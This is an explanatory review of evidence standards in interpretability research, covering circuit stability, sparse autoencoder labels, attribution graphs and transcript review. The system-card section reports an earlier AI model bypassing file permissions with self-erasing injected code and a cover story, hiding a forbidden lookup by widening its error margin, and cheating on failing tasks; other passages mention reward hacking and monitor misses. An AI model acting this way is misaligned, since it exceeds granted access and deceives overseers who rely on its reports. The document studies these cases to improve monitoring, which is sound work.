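| Prompts | every clean and corrupted pair, and the templates that produced them |
| Baseline runs | the measure used, and its value on both prompts of each pair |
| Patching | the direction of the replacement, and every component's score on every pair |
| Selection | the averaging method, the cut-off, when the researcher chose it, and the scores below it |
| Sufficiency | the leads behind the faithfulness score, and what replaced the activations outside the circuit |
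| Minimality | the change after removing each component |

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the behaviour depends on a component, while restoring a clean activation tests whether the component can bring the behaviour back. The results can differ if another component compensates for the corrupted one. Some heads make the right answer less likely and have negative scores, so researchers should state whether they ranked heads by signed or absolute values.

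The full table of scores can be small. GPT-2 small, which many of these studies use, has 144 attention heads, so 1,000 pairs of prompts produce 144,000 numbers at one score per head for each pair.

### How much the result depends on the choices

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the variation in scores for edges, the connections between components, in three language models on three tasks: IOI, matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, and completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. On GPT-2 small, they calculated each edge's exact effect for each prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean.

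Exact scores take two model runs per edge per prompt, so most researchers use edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation, to estimate the effect of a replacement. EAP scores varied even more, and their standard deviations often exceeded the mean.

If heads vary as much as edges do, using a different batch of prompts could add head C to the circuit or remove it. With a mean of 30%, a standard deviation of 15 points and 20 pairs of prompts, the 95% interval for its average runs from about 23% to 37%, which includes the 25% cut-off. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval runs from about 17% to 43% and includes both cut-offs.

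To see how often this happens to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original one, sampling with replacement, and searched for the circuit again each time. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two-head and three-head circuits above have an index of 2/3. The average index was 0.561, which for two circuits of 20 edges each means about 14 shared edges. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.799, but they did not paraphrase the verb task, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

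They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. A researcher who has saved every component's score on every prompt can do most of this check without rerunning the model, by averaging different selections of the saved scores and reapplying the cut-off. She needs new runs only to test how faithful the resulting circuits are.

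Changing the method had larger effects than changing the data. On the year task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and replacement value. Six produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, so they were about equally good by that measure. One of the six circuits had 28 edges and another had 10, and their Jaccard index was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared edges. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size. It would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

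The results for the other two tasks are harder to interpret because every combination gave a circuit that disagreed with this model on at least 69% of inputs. The instability of these circuits is weak evidence about whether circuits that match its behavior would also be unstable.

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps and averages the gradients, giving each step equal weight. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Their circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's did, or more.

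They had less success with changes in wording. When they found a separate circuit for each sentence in the verb task, the sentence templates for GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped heavily, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. This seems to conflict with the index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, but that figure came from circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging over several templates can hide differences in how the model handles each one. Reporting scores by template lets readers check for this.

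### The score for the finished circuit

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, or removes its contribution. She can set a component's activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared such choices on a published IOI circuit. Values from other prompts gave lower faithfulness than averages did, but the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole components, not of single edges. The version of the circuit that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100%, meaning it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

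A small denominator can also make a faithfulness score look terrible. Wu, Tonin and Cevher measure unfaithfulness as the distance between the faithfulness score and 1. For one sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges, though a larger circuit should do better. They found that such extreme values usually occur when the denominator, the full model's response to the change of prompt, is close to zero. If the model's lead changes by 6 and the circuit misses by 0.6, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the model's lead changes by 0.05, the same miss gives 12. Publishing the two leads along with the ratio lets readers see whether a bad score comes from a bad circuit or a small denominator.

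### A dispute over how networks combine permutations

The two contradictory explanations that Lan and colleagues cite concern a tiny network whose task mathematicians understand completely. The network receives two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and has to output the permutation that results from doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs.

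Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = tr[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)]

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum.

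The evidence for this formula looked strong. Two patterns it predicted explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the main part of the hidden layer's activity that corresponded to ρ(ab), the network's error measure rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design on the same task but got a different result. Before the ReLU function set negative values to zero, each neuron's input took only a few distinct values, and each value corresponded to a coset. In the simplest case, a coset here is the set of permutations that put a particular object in a particular position.

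In one example, the first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron, depending on its coset, and the second contributes one of the same five values. The contributions cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain position. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and knowing which ones occur is enough to identify the answer without matrix multiplication.

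Stander and colleagues then went through the earlier evidence and compared it with their own:

| Finding | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs follow the patterns from the formula | predicts it | predicts it |
| Removing the weights tied to those patterns ruins performance | predicts it | consistent with it |
| Each neuron's inputs take a few distinct values | does not predict it | predicts it |
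| Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the error | does not predict it | predicts it |

The last finding comes from an experiment they designed to test the coset account. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs as well as for zero, so a zero output does not always mean that two contributions cancelled. If the activation is the absolute value instead, the output is zero only when they cancel. They also failed to find the matrix lookup table or the multiplication, except in the simple case where the network tracks whether a permutation is odd or even.

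Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the network's weights contain a small set of vectors, which the matrices from the first account swap around. Both teams had missed this structure. It explains why the weights line up with the matrices. It also explains the cosets, since a neuron's input depends on where each vector ends up, and there are only a few possibilities.

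They tested their explanation by turning it into a proof. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and calculates an accuracy the network is certain to reach. If the explanation is good, the program can do this faster than by trying every input. For permutations of five objects, it ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not obtain a useful guarantee using only the earlier explanations.

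That result favours the combined account, but more than half of the networks lack such a strong guarantee. Their weaker guarantees may mean that the explanation is incomplete, or only that the proof method is too loose.

### Which intermediate results would have helped?

The most useful record would have been each neuron's input before the ReLU, for each of the 120 permutations. The main network of Chughtai and colleagues had 128 neurons, and each received separate contributions from its left and right inputs, so the record would have been 128 × 2 × 120 = 30,720 numbers. A histogram of these numbers for almost any neuron would have shown the distinct values. Chughtai and colleagues released their code, so anyone could have produced the histogram. But the coset account took ten months to appear, and the reconciliation took another ten.

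Chughtai and colleagues had already published another clue, a breakdown of what the main group of neurons represented. The two inputs, ρ(a) and ρ(b), accounted for 39.6% and 37.1% of the variance. The product ρ(ab), which was central to their explanation, accounted for 11.3%, and 12.1% remained unexplained. They suggested that the unexplained part was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU, and showed that removing that part did not affect performance.

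Publishing an intermediate result did not by itself show which algorithm the model used. The removal experiments could not show this either, because deleting a pattern from the activations does the same damage whichever algorithm produced it. Readers needed a rival explanation and an experiment for which the two explanations predicted different results. Neuron-level records make it easier to think of a rival explanation, but someone still has to examine them with that aim.

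Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for continuous review, built around a platform they propose for replications and criticism. Researchers would turn practices that prove useful on the platform into guidelines, and auditors would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. One proposed guideline is to run the method on a random model or with scrambled labels, where it should find nothing. In the permutation case, an auditor could have linked the claim that "the hidden layer multiplies matrices" to the 11.3% figure and to the later failure to replicate.

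The proposal comes from a position paper, and nobody has yet tested whether such a platform would resolve disputes faster. The platform would also depend on researchers spending time on other people's results. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set minimum requirements, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

### Named outputs in MURANO

Software can make the records easier to keep. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework that builds an interpretability experiment from separate steps. Each step declares which named results it needs and which it produces. For example, one step might record activations, the next might score the attention heads, and a third might ablate the selected heads. The framework checks that the required inputs exist before it runs a step. It also gives components standard addresses,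 so "L9H6" refers to the same head from one step to the next.

The framework's record can still be incomplete. If two steps use the same name for their outputs, the later result replaces the earlier one, though the framework gives a warning. When a researcher saves her results, the framework skips any type of data it cannot store. She still has to choose distinct names and check the saved files.

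Bayat Makou and colleagues used the framework to repeat parts of two published studies. One, the original IOI study of GPT-2 small, had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name and two "negative mover" heads that work against it. The team replaced each head's output with its value from a corrupted prompt. The three largest drops in the lead came from replacing the name movers, and the two largest rises came from replacing the negative movers, as the original study would suggest.

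Two other results matched less well. The original study also described heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Corrupting their signal lowered the lead for two of the name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts, but raised it by 4.9% for the third. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced all three name movers with their average activity, the lead barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. This experiment did not show that the heads with the largest individual effects were necessary, perhaps because other heads compensated. A report that the study "replicated the name movers" would have been accurate but would have omitted both results.

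The other study had found a direction in the activations of LLaMA-2-13B that separates true statements from false ones. Adding this direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's responses to true and false statements, compared with 85% in the original. Subtracting it from true statements closed 98% of the gap, compared with 97%. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the activations matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons.

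These reproductions show that the framework can express such experiments and that its outputs are detailed enough to reveal a partial mismatch. Bayat Makou and colleagues used fixed prompts and settings, so they did not test how much the results depend on them. They also did not measure whether named outputs help others reproduce or check a study.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Critics of circuit analysis argue that several different circuits may reproduce a behaviour equally well. If so, a researcher could publish every prompt, score and cut-off and still have no grounds for calling her circuit the explanation. The two circuits for the year task seem to be an example, since they have nearly the same error rate but share only three edges.

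Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of the changes in circuits. The data may not single out one circuit even with unlimited prompts, or the search may be unstable because the sample is small and the scores are approximate. Their experiments measure how much the circuits change but cannot show which cause is responsible. Better methods could fix the instability but not the lack of a unique answer. *Certified Circuits*, a proposal from February 2026, addresses only the instability. It offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset, which would not rule out a different circuit that works just as well.

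Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that a single circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways and the model may process each phrasing differently. They tested models trained to have few non-zero weights, which other researchers had found to have smaller circuits. Circuits for different phrasings of the same task overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the extra overlap was not clear evidence of a shared method.

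It is also unclear what counts as finding the same circuit twice. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so two models could use the same mechanism in differently numbered heads. He tracked heads that attend to the previous word in four sizes of the Pythia model, each trained nine times from different random starting points. The heads appeared at about the same stage of training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied considerably more. A claim about what a head does may therefore hold in another model even if the head is in a different location.

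Full reporting cannot establish that a circuit is the only one that fits, so the objection is sound on that point, and a researcher with all the records should still describe her result as one circuit that fits. But the objection applies at least as strongly to publishing the diagram alone, because a single diagram suggests a single answer. With the scores from many resampled datasets, she can instead report how often each component appears. If heads A and B appear in all 100 circuits and head C appears in 55, readers can see that A and B are better supported than C.

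How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the circuit. Any circuit that passes the sufficiency test on a fixed set of prompts is enough for someone who wants a compact approximation of the model on those prompts. Changing the model's behaviour by editing the circuit requires more, because the edit has to work on prompts the researcher never tried. Wu, Tonin and Cevher patched a circuit taken from one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

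## Reporting how internal features are found and named

Attention heads and neurons are hard to use for explaining a language model, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in the model's activity that they hope each match one concept. Training identifies each feature only by a number, so someone has to work out what it represents and name it. If the name is wrong, any explanation that uses it will be wrong too, even if every measurement is accurate.

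### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one place in a model. It turns each activation x into a longer list of numbers, h, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Each position in h is a feature, and a feature fires on a text when its number is above zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

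h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

Training adjusts the weights W and b to make the loss small. The loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation x̂ and large entries in h, and the二 second penalty pushes most entries of h to zero. The researcher sets λ. A higher λ makes fewer features fire but usually leaves more of x out of x̂. The difference x − x̂ is activity that no feature explains, so the researcher should report its size along with the number of features and how many fire at once.

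Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned meaningful features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The matching pursuit SAE improved its reconstruction without learning those features.

### Following one feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the idea of hiding a mistake. She compares passages about someone hiding a mistake with similar passages in which nobody does, and feature 812 separates them best. She then reads the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. All 20 fit, so she labels the feature "hiding a mistake".

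She then checks the label on 10,000 passages that people have already marked by hand. The counts here are invented.

| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Feature is silent | 480 | 9,320 | 9,800 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The feature detects hidden mistakes with a precision of 120/200 (60%) and a recall of 120/600 (20%). The 20 strongest examples showed neither the low precision nor the low recall.

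The 80 passages that don't fit may point to a better label. If most of them describe people deleting old files, the feature might represent removing traces of any kind. The 480 missed passages could result from feature absorption. *DECODE* (2026) describes this as a feature seeming to track a concept but having arbitrary exceptions, where another feature fires instead. Tests that look at one feature at a time don't detect this. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring recall, then using interventions to check whether absorption explains the misses.

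Few researchers have 10,000 hand-marked passages. Usually one language model writes the label from examples, and another uses the label to predict which new passages make the feature fire. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) gave the first model 40 passages spread across weak and strong activations, then tested the label on 50 passages that made the feature fire and 50 random ones that didn't. Balancing the test matters because a judge who always predicted that feature 812 wouldn't fire would be right on 98% of the full 10,000 passages.

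But a balanced test flatters the label of a rare feature, much as METR's monitors look more reliable where cheating is common. A judge who applied the label perfectly would recognise 30 of the 50 firing passages and wrongly pick two or three of the silent ones, so about 92% of its predictions of firing would be right. On the full set only 120 of 600 would be, or 20%, and F1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.30. (Precision and recall trade places when the label predicts the feature instead of the other way round, so researchers should state which they mean.)

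*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It adds passages on which the labeled feature is silent but a feature with a similar direction fires, so a vague label is more likely to fail. The researchers tested 100 features whose removal did the most damage and 100 random ones, and two language models tested each other's labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) mentions another method, in which a model writes new texts that fit the label and researchers check whether the feature fires on them. This can reveal low recall, which can't be detected from passages chosen because the feature fires.

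When no label works for a feature, the label-writer may have done badly, or the feature may have no single meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) distinguishes these cases by asking a judge to find the one passage that doesn't belong among several on which the feature fires. If the judge can find it, the other passages have something in common that the label missed.

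Finally, the researcher can test what the feature does by adding its direction to the model's activations, which is called steering. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model, describes steering with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" on a task where the model had hunted for login credentials. Strong steering towards the feature reduced the hunting because the model refused the task more often. Steering away from it also reduced the hunting, but in that case the model did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic plotted refusals and hunting separately, which shows this difference that the hunting rate alone would have hidden.

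| Stage | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training | model, layer, number of features, average number firing, unexplained activity |
| Selection | the rule, how many features it considered, and the runners-up |
| Example texts | the strongest, a random sample of all firings, and silent passages that fit the label |
| Label | who or what wrote it, earlier versions, and features that no label fitted |
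| Label score | precision and recall, the mix of test passages, and the judge |
| Intervention | the effect at several strengths in both directions, and the effect of random directions |

### How reliable the scores are

*SAEBench* (2025) is the standard collection of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests. To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma-2-2b SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

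| Test | What it measures | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | how well a few features can classify texts | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated labels | how well labels predict firing | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, top 500 features | whether removing features removes a classifier's bias | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 features | whether removing features harms only the intended classifier | 0.094 | 0.083 |

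For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. When measured with the top 500 features, TPP and SCR scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs.

The automated label score is less useful for choosing between similar designs than its apparent precision suggests. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly distinguishable from chance, and the label score was not one of them. For most measures, differences between training runs and between checkpoints were larger than differences between variants. A researcher who trains each variant once may therefore choose one that scored highest only because of its random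 starting point.

Chanin also used artificial data to check some tests against known answers. He couldn't check the label score this way because artificial features have no meaning that words could describe. His audit therefore doesn't show whether a higher label score means that an SAE has found truer features.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features from image models to concepts that people had marked in images, then tested the matches on pairs of images that differed in one attribute. SAEs with more features sometimes did worse, and moderate sizes gave the best results. In Anthropic's circuit-tracing work on language models, by contrast, two automated interpretability scores rose with the number of features. The studies used different kinds of model and feature, so their results don't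 directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that a larger dictionary of features is easier to interpret.

### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's version. In the paper's first example, an 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

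A language model alternates between attention layers and blocks of neurons called MLPs. The researchers first built a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, takes the place of the MLPs. They trained the transcoder to predict the MLPs' outputs from features. With 10 million features, the replacement model predicted the same next word-piece as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

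Half of the replacement model's outputs didn't match the original model's, so for each prompt the researchers added error terms that supply whatever the features missed. They also fixed the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the researchers put the missing activity back in. The error terms have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't show where they came from. The graph shows what information attention moved between words, but not why the model moved it.

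Each arrow's strength is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes those with little influence on the output. People then name the remaining features and combine similar ones into groups. Three features that fire on "Digital" in different contexts became one group, because only the word's first letter, D, matters in this prompt. Finally, the researchers reversed the activity of each group in the original model and checked whether later groups changed as expected from the graph.

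| Step | Where judgement enters | Score for what was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | number of features, and how few may fire | outputs match on 50% of the test prompts |
| Error terms | the decision to hold attention fixed | completeness and replacement scores |
| Pruning | the cut-off | the same scores, with pruned features counted as errors |
| Naming | a person reads the examples | none for the hand-written labels |
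| Grouping | a person decides which features play the same role | none |
| Intervention | strength, and the range of layers | agreement between predicted and measured effects |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important features comes from other features or the prompt rather than from error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only routes from the prompt to the output that avoid error terms. For one prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph from transcoders trained separately for each layer had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37, so publishing completeness alone would have hidden most of the difference between the graphs.

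Pruning also reduces completeness. For another acronym, a loose cut-off left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and 0.70, and a strict one left 27 nodes and 0.58. Reporting these figures lets readers decide whether the simpler graph is worth the loss.

The scores do not cover the final, simplified diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether these were sufficient to explain the output, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". They also left readers to judge whether the groups made sense. No automatic grouping method they tried covered every case they needed.

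The intervention results are encouraging over short distances. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. In the acronym tests, the researchers chose the range of layers that most suppressed the output, which makes a visible effect more likely. It would be fairer to report the results for the other ranges too.

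Readers can check some of this because the researchers published interactive versions of the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also announced software for making graphs of openly available models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Features as evidence in a system card

Developers now use these methods to support statements about safety. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic claims that in a few rare cases earlier versions of the model broke a rule, internally represented the action as a violation, and then covered it up. Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in the final version. The claim about earlier versions is based on two episodes, which Anthropic analysed with SAE features and an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser's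 descriptions can include false details.

In one episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it got around this by injecting code into a configuration file. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards, and in a code comment it gave an innocent reason for this, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. But a "strategic manipulation" feature fired during the clean-up, and the verbaliser described it as "cleanup to avoid detection".

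In the other episode, the model accidentally came across an answer in a search after being told not to look it up. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. The model's written reasoning already shows the concealment, so the features add little evidence for that part of the claim. The claim about the first episode depends more on the features and the verbaliser, because the code comment offers another explanation.

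| Anthropic shows | Anthropic omits |
|---|---|
| excerpts from the transcripts, with feature activity marked | how often the same features fire in ordinary runs |
| texts on which each feature fires most strongly | random texts on which it fires |
| words that each feature makes more likely | precision and recall of the labels |
| the layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model | the number of features and the unexplained activity |
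| steering tests for some other features | steering tests for the features in these two episodes |

Without recall figures, readers also cannot tell how much to infer when a feature does not fire. Anthropic notes that no concerning features fired when the model wrote the search that revealed the answer, and takes this as a sign that the search was an accident. This would be weak evidence if those features were like feature 812, which does not fire on 80% of passages about hiding a mistake and 99% of other passages. The absence of feature 812 therefore lowers the odds of a hidden mistake by only about a fifth, while its firing raises them more than twentyfold. Anthropic looked at several features, which are less likely to all miss the same thing than a single feature is to miss it, but readers have no figures for working out how much less likely.

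Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic does report a disagreement between its methods. When the model deleted a test file, the verbaliser's output repeatedly mentioned a grader, but the team found no feature for grader awareness. The team trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, and the SAE's size and reconstruction error would help a reviewer judge that explanation.

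The card also uses emotion vectors, which are directions that Anthropic derived from stories about characters feeling a particular emotion. In tasks the model was failing, activation of a "desperation" vector rose, then fell once the model found a shortcut. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that this pattern fits two explanations. Something like desperation may drive the cheating, or the vector may only track the kind of situation the model is in, which people tend to describe in emotional words.

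Anthropic reports emotion vectors but no SAE features for the failing tasks, and SAE features but no emotion vectors for the two cover-ups. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during the cover-ups while the concealment features fired, a monitor that tracked only emotion vectors would miss this kind of behaviour. Testing this would only require the second set of measurements on transcripts that Anthropic has already analysed, and Peiris acknowledges that Anthropic may already have the results.

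### Do pictures persuade more than they prove?

A transcript with "strategic manipulation" highlighted over the model's own code is memorable, as is a diagram in which "Digital" leads to D, and critics worry that readers will take such pictures as proof. This could happen without any dishonesty. For example, a figure showing the 20 strongest examples of feature 812 would be accurate but would suggest a precision of 100%. Lan and colleagues list this kind of selection among the field's common pitfalls and recommend random or complete samples of the data, including failures.

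Random examples would expose the weak precision. If the researcher drew 20 of the feature's firings at random, the chance that all would fit the label is 0.6²⁰, about 1 in 27,000. But random firings can't be used to measure recall, because they leave out every passage on which the feature didn't fire. A random sample of features, such as the 50 from each model that Ameisen and colleagues published, shows how interpretable features are in general, but it doesn't establish that the particular feature behind a claim is interpretable.

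Baselines show how often the same result would appear by chance. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview during training flagged a transcript when a feature's activity reached the top 1% for a comparison set. Anthropic doesn't say how many features it monitored, but if there were 50 and they fired independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would set off at least one. It did remove groups of transcripts in which a feature fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept, and staff reviewed the most worrying transcripts by hand. For this purpose, a feature only has to help reviewers find the right transcript, because they can then read it and see that the model searched for the grading files. They can't check a claim about what the model represented internally this way, so that claim needs a baseline.

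Neither safeguard covers the hand-made groups in an attribution graph. For those, the best protection is to write down a prediction before each intervention and publish the predictions that fail. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. The result is striking, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91. The researchers reported that result too and warned against reading much into the digits.

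## Reviewing a staged report and what it reveals

A full staged report can contain hundreds of transcripts, thousands of verdicts and a score for every component of a model on every prompt. Most reviewers do not have time to read it all, so they have to decide what to read first and how much they can conclude from what they have read.

### An order of work

Suppose a reviewer receives the records of the invented evaluation with 500 planned runs and a headline pass rate of 60%. She could work in this order:

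1. Trace the headline claim back to raw records. The flow table shows that 60% means 270 passes among 450 graded runs. She picks one pass, finds its line in the ledger, and follows it to the verdict, the judge's reason and the step of the transcript that the reason cites. If a link is missing, she asks for it before going on.
2. Check the counts. The ledger should have 500 lines, there should be a transcript for each of the 480 finished runs, and the 450 verdicts should belong to 450 different runs. This takes minutes and reveals missing or duplicate runs.
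3. Read a random sample. She draws the runs herself and decides whether each run succeeded before looking at the recorded verdict.
4. Read the borderline and surprising cases. Borderline cases include split votes, human overrides and unreadable answers. Surprising ones include failures on the easiest tasks, and passes that took far fewer steps than usual.
5. Recompute the headline number from the verdicts, first by the author's rule and then by any other rule she finds reasonable.

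She reads the random sample before the odd cases because only the random sample lets her estimate how common a problem is. If three of ten split verdicts are wrong, she can't conclude that 30% of all verdicts are wrong, since she chose those ten for being doubtful. She recomputes the pass rate last because correct arithmetic on wrong verdicts would only reproduce the author's number. If she overturns 12 passes after reading the runs, the pass rate among graded runs falls from 60% to 57%.

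A reviewer can check a circuit in the same order. They first trace one attention head in the diagram to its scores on individual prompts, then read a random sample of the prompts, look at the heads just below the cut-off, and reapply the cut-off to a different set of prompts.

Tracing one claim can be enough to find a serious error. In a study that Bai and colleagues checked, an AI research agent claimed strong support for its proposed circuit for the IOI task. In its own results, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's lead for the correct name, so on average the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. In another study, removing the claimed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

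### What a sample can detect

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs and the reviewer reads n runs at random, the chance that she reads at least one run with the behaviour is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five transcripts, she has a 41% chance of seeing a behaviour present in 10% of runs, and a 5% chance of seeing one present in 1%. To find how many transcripts she needs for a given chance P, she can rearrange the formula and round up:

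n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance with 5 transcripts | Chance with 30 transcripts | Transcripts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 299 |

These figures assume that she recognises the behaviour whenever she reads it. If she recognises it only half the time, a behaviour in 10% of runs is as hard to find as one that occurs in 5% of runs and that she always recognises, so she needs 59 transcripts instead of 29. The formula also assumes a very large set of runs. If there are only 500 runs and five contain the behaviour, 225 transcripts are enough for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

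Her chance of seeing the behaviour also depends on how she draws the sample. Suppose it occurs in every run on ten of the 100 tasks and nowhere else. She has a 10% chance of seeing it if she reads all five runs of one random task, but a 42% chance if she reads one run from each of five random tasks.

A sample without any problems rules out less than a reviewer might expect. If she reads five transcripts and none shows the behaviour, she can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in less than about 45% of runs. With 30 transcripts, the limit is about 10%. For larger samples the limit is approximately 3/n, so 300 transcripts give a limit of about 1%.

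A validated scanner can make rare behaviour easier to find. In the earlier example of METR's monitor, 17 of the 66 flagged runs contained reward hacking. Five random transcripts from the flagged runs would include a case about 79% of the time, compared with about 10% for five from the full set of 1,000. But the monitor missed three cases among the other 934 runs, and a reviewer would have to read nearly 600 of those runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case.

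### Condensing very long runs

Reading a sample of whole transcripts is impractical when a single run is millions of tokens long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package for reviewing such runs, developed at the UK's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs.

Transect numbers the agent's outputs in order and places everything else on that timeline. Structural scanners copy facts from the log, such as token use, messages from the human operator, and the launch of sub-agents, to which the main agent delegates work. Judged scanners ask a language model to label what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluator defined. A reviewer can open any labelled stretch of the timeline to see the transcript excerpts behind it. She can also recompute totals from the stored labels without paying for new model calls.

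The team demonstrated the package on one run by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent received a research question from an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to write its own paper on it. The run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents. Reading them all would take about 650 hours at 250 words a minute, assuming three words for every four tokens.

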